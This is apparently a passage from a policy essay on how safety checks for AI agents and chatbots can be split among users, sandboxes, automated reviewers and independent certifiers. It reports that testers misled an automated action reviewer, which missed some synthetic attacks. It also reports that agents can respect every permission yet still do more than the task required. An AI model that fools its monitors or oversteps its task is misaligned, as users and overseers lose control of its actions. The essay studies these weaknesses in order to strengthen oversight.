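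Answering 720 prompts at 20 seconds each would take someone four hours. If seven of the actions were dangerous, a person who caught 13.6% would stop about one, and an automated reviewer that caught 89% would stop about six. This design uses two of the three ways to reduce the burden on users, since the sandbox removes hazards and the reviewer checks what is left. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises companies to adjust the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review.

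The automated reviewer needs checking too. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security and that testers misled it. Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried on it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Both companies chose and published their own tests, so users would have better warrant if an independent certifier tested each new version with planted dangerous commands and reported how many got through.

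Fixed limits also don't specify what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can respect every permission and still do more than the task required. Users are well placed to check whether an agent is doing what they want. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. The difference suggests that people pay attention when the question is about their own aims, though a rejected plan isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

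Agents should therefore ask users to approve a plan written in plain language, and leave most individual commands to the sandbox and the reviewer. When an agent does ask about a command, it should state whether the user can undo the action.

### When one conversation covers several uses

Few real uses fit a single category, so the checks within one use can be divided between the user and others. A shopkeeper's program for sending invoices is partly code that she can test and partly a store of her customers' bank details. She can test whether the totals are right, and a security expert or a tested payment service can protect the details. This costs more than a single check, and a small business owner may skip the part she can't see. Building the safe option into the tools she already uses would help.

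General-purpose assistants raise a harder objection. A user might ask a chatbot to translate a message to his grandmother, then the label on her medicine, and then ask how many tablets she should take. In three questions he has moved from the safest of the five cases to one of the most dangerous, while the interface has looked the same. He is unlikely to sort each question by risk.

The product, rather than the user, has to detect when a conversation turns to drug doses. If 200 of 10,000 messages concern doses, software that recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 190 dose questions, miss ten and flag 98 other messages. Those 98 mistakes would do almost no harm if a flag only made the chatbot take doses from an approved label, but if a flag ended the conversation, people would soon look for another chatbot.

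The less certain the software is about the subject, the milder its response should be. The FDA's proposed grid of independence and possible harm could guide how strict each response is. The ten missed questions remain a weakness, and testers should measure how often such misses occur in the middle of long, mixed conversations, where a change of subject may be harder to detect.

### What users still have to do

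Taking checks away from users may make them less careful, because they expect others to catch mistakes. Calabresi believed that workers' compensation, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, had greatly reduced accidents at work. Posner replies that its effect is unclear, and that it may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Peltzman, the critic of the 1962 drug law, similarly claimed in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of the 1966 car standards by driving more dangerously. Later research has generally found that riskier driving offset much less of the benefits than he claimed.

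The danger with AI is that users will stop noticing when certification has failed. Suppose a faulty update causes a system to give 10,000 harmful answers a week. If users recognise and report one in 100, there are 100 reports. If they rely on the system so completely that they report only one in 1,000, there are ten. Ten similar reports could still reveal the fault if one person reads them all, but not if they go to ten different companies that have built products on the same model.

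Skills can also fade. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Employers could give professionals regular time to practise without AI. This makes less sense for patients, who never learned to judge drug doses, so certifiers have to repeat their tests instead.

Three tasks should stay with users even when a system is certified. One is to match the tool to the purpose, since a certificate for checking invoices doesn't cover tax advice. A clear label makes this easy, but only the user knows how she will use the answer.

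Users can also weigh the stakes. A certifier can publish an error rate of one in 200, but the user has to decide whether that risk is acceptable to her. A traveller with a spare day may accept a chatbot's train times, while one on her way to a funeral may want to ring the station.

The last check is to report faults. A useful report includes the question, the answer and what went wrong, and the product should add the version automatically. The report should go to the certifier as well as the developer, because the developer may prefer to fix the problem quietly.
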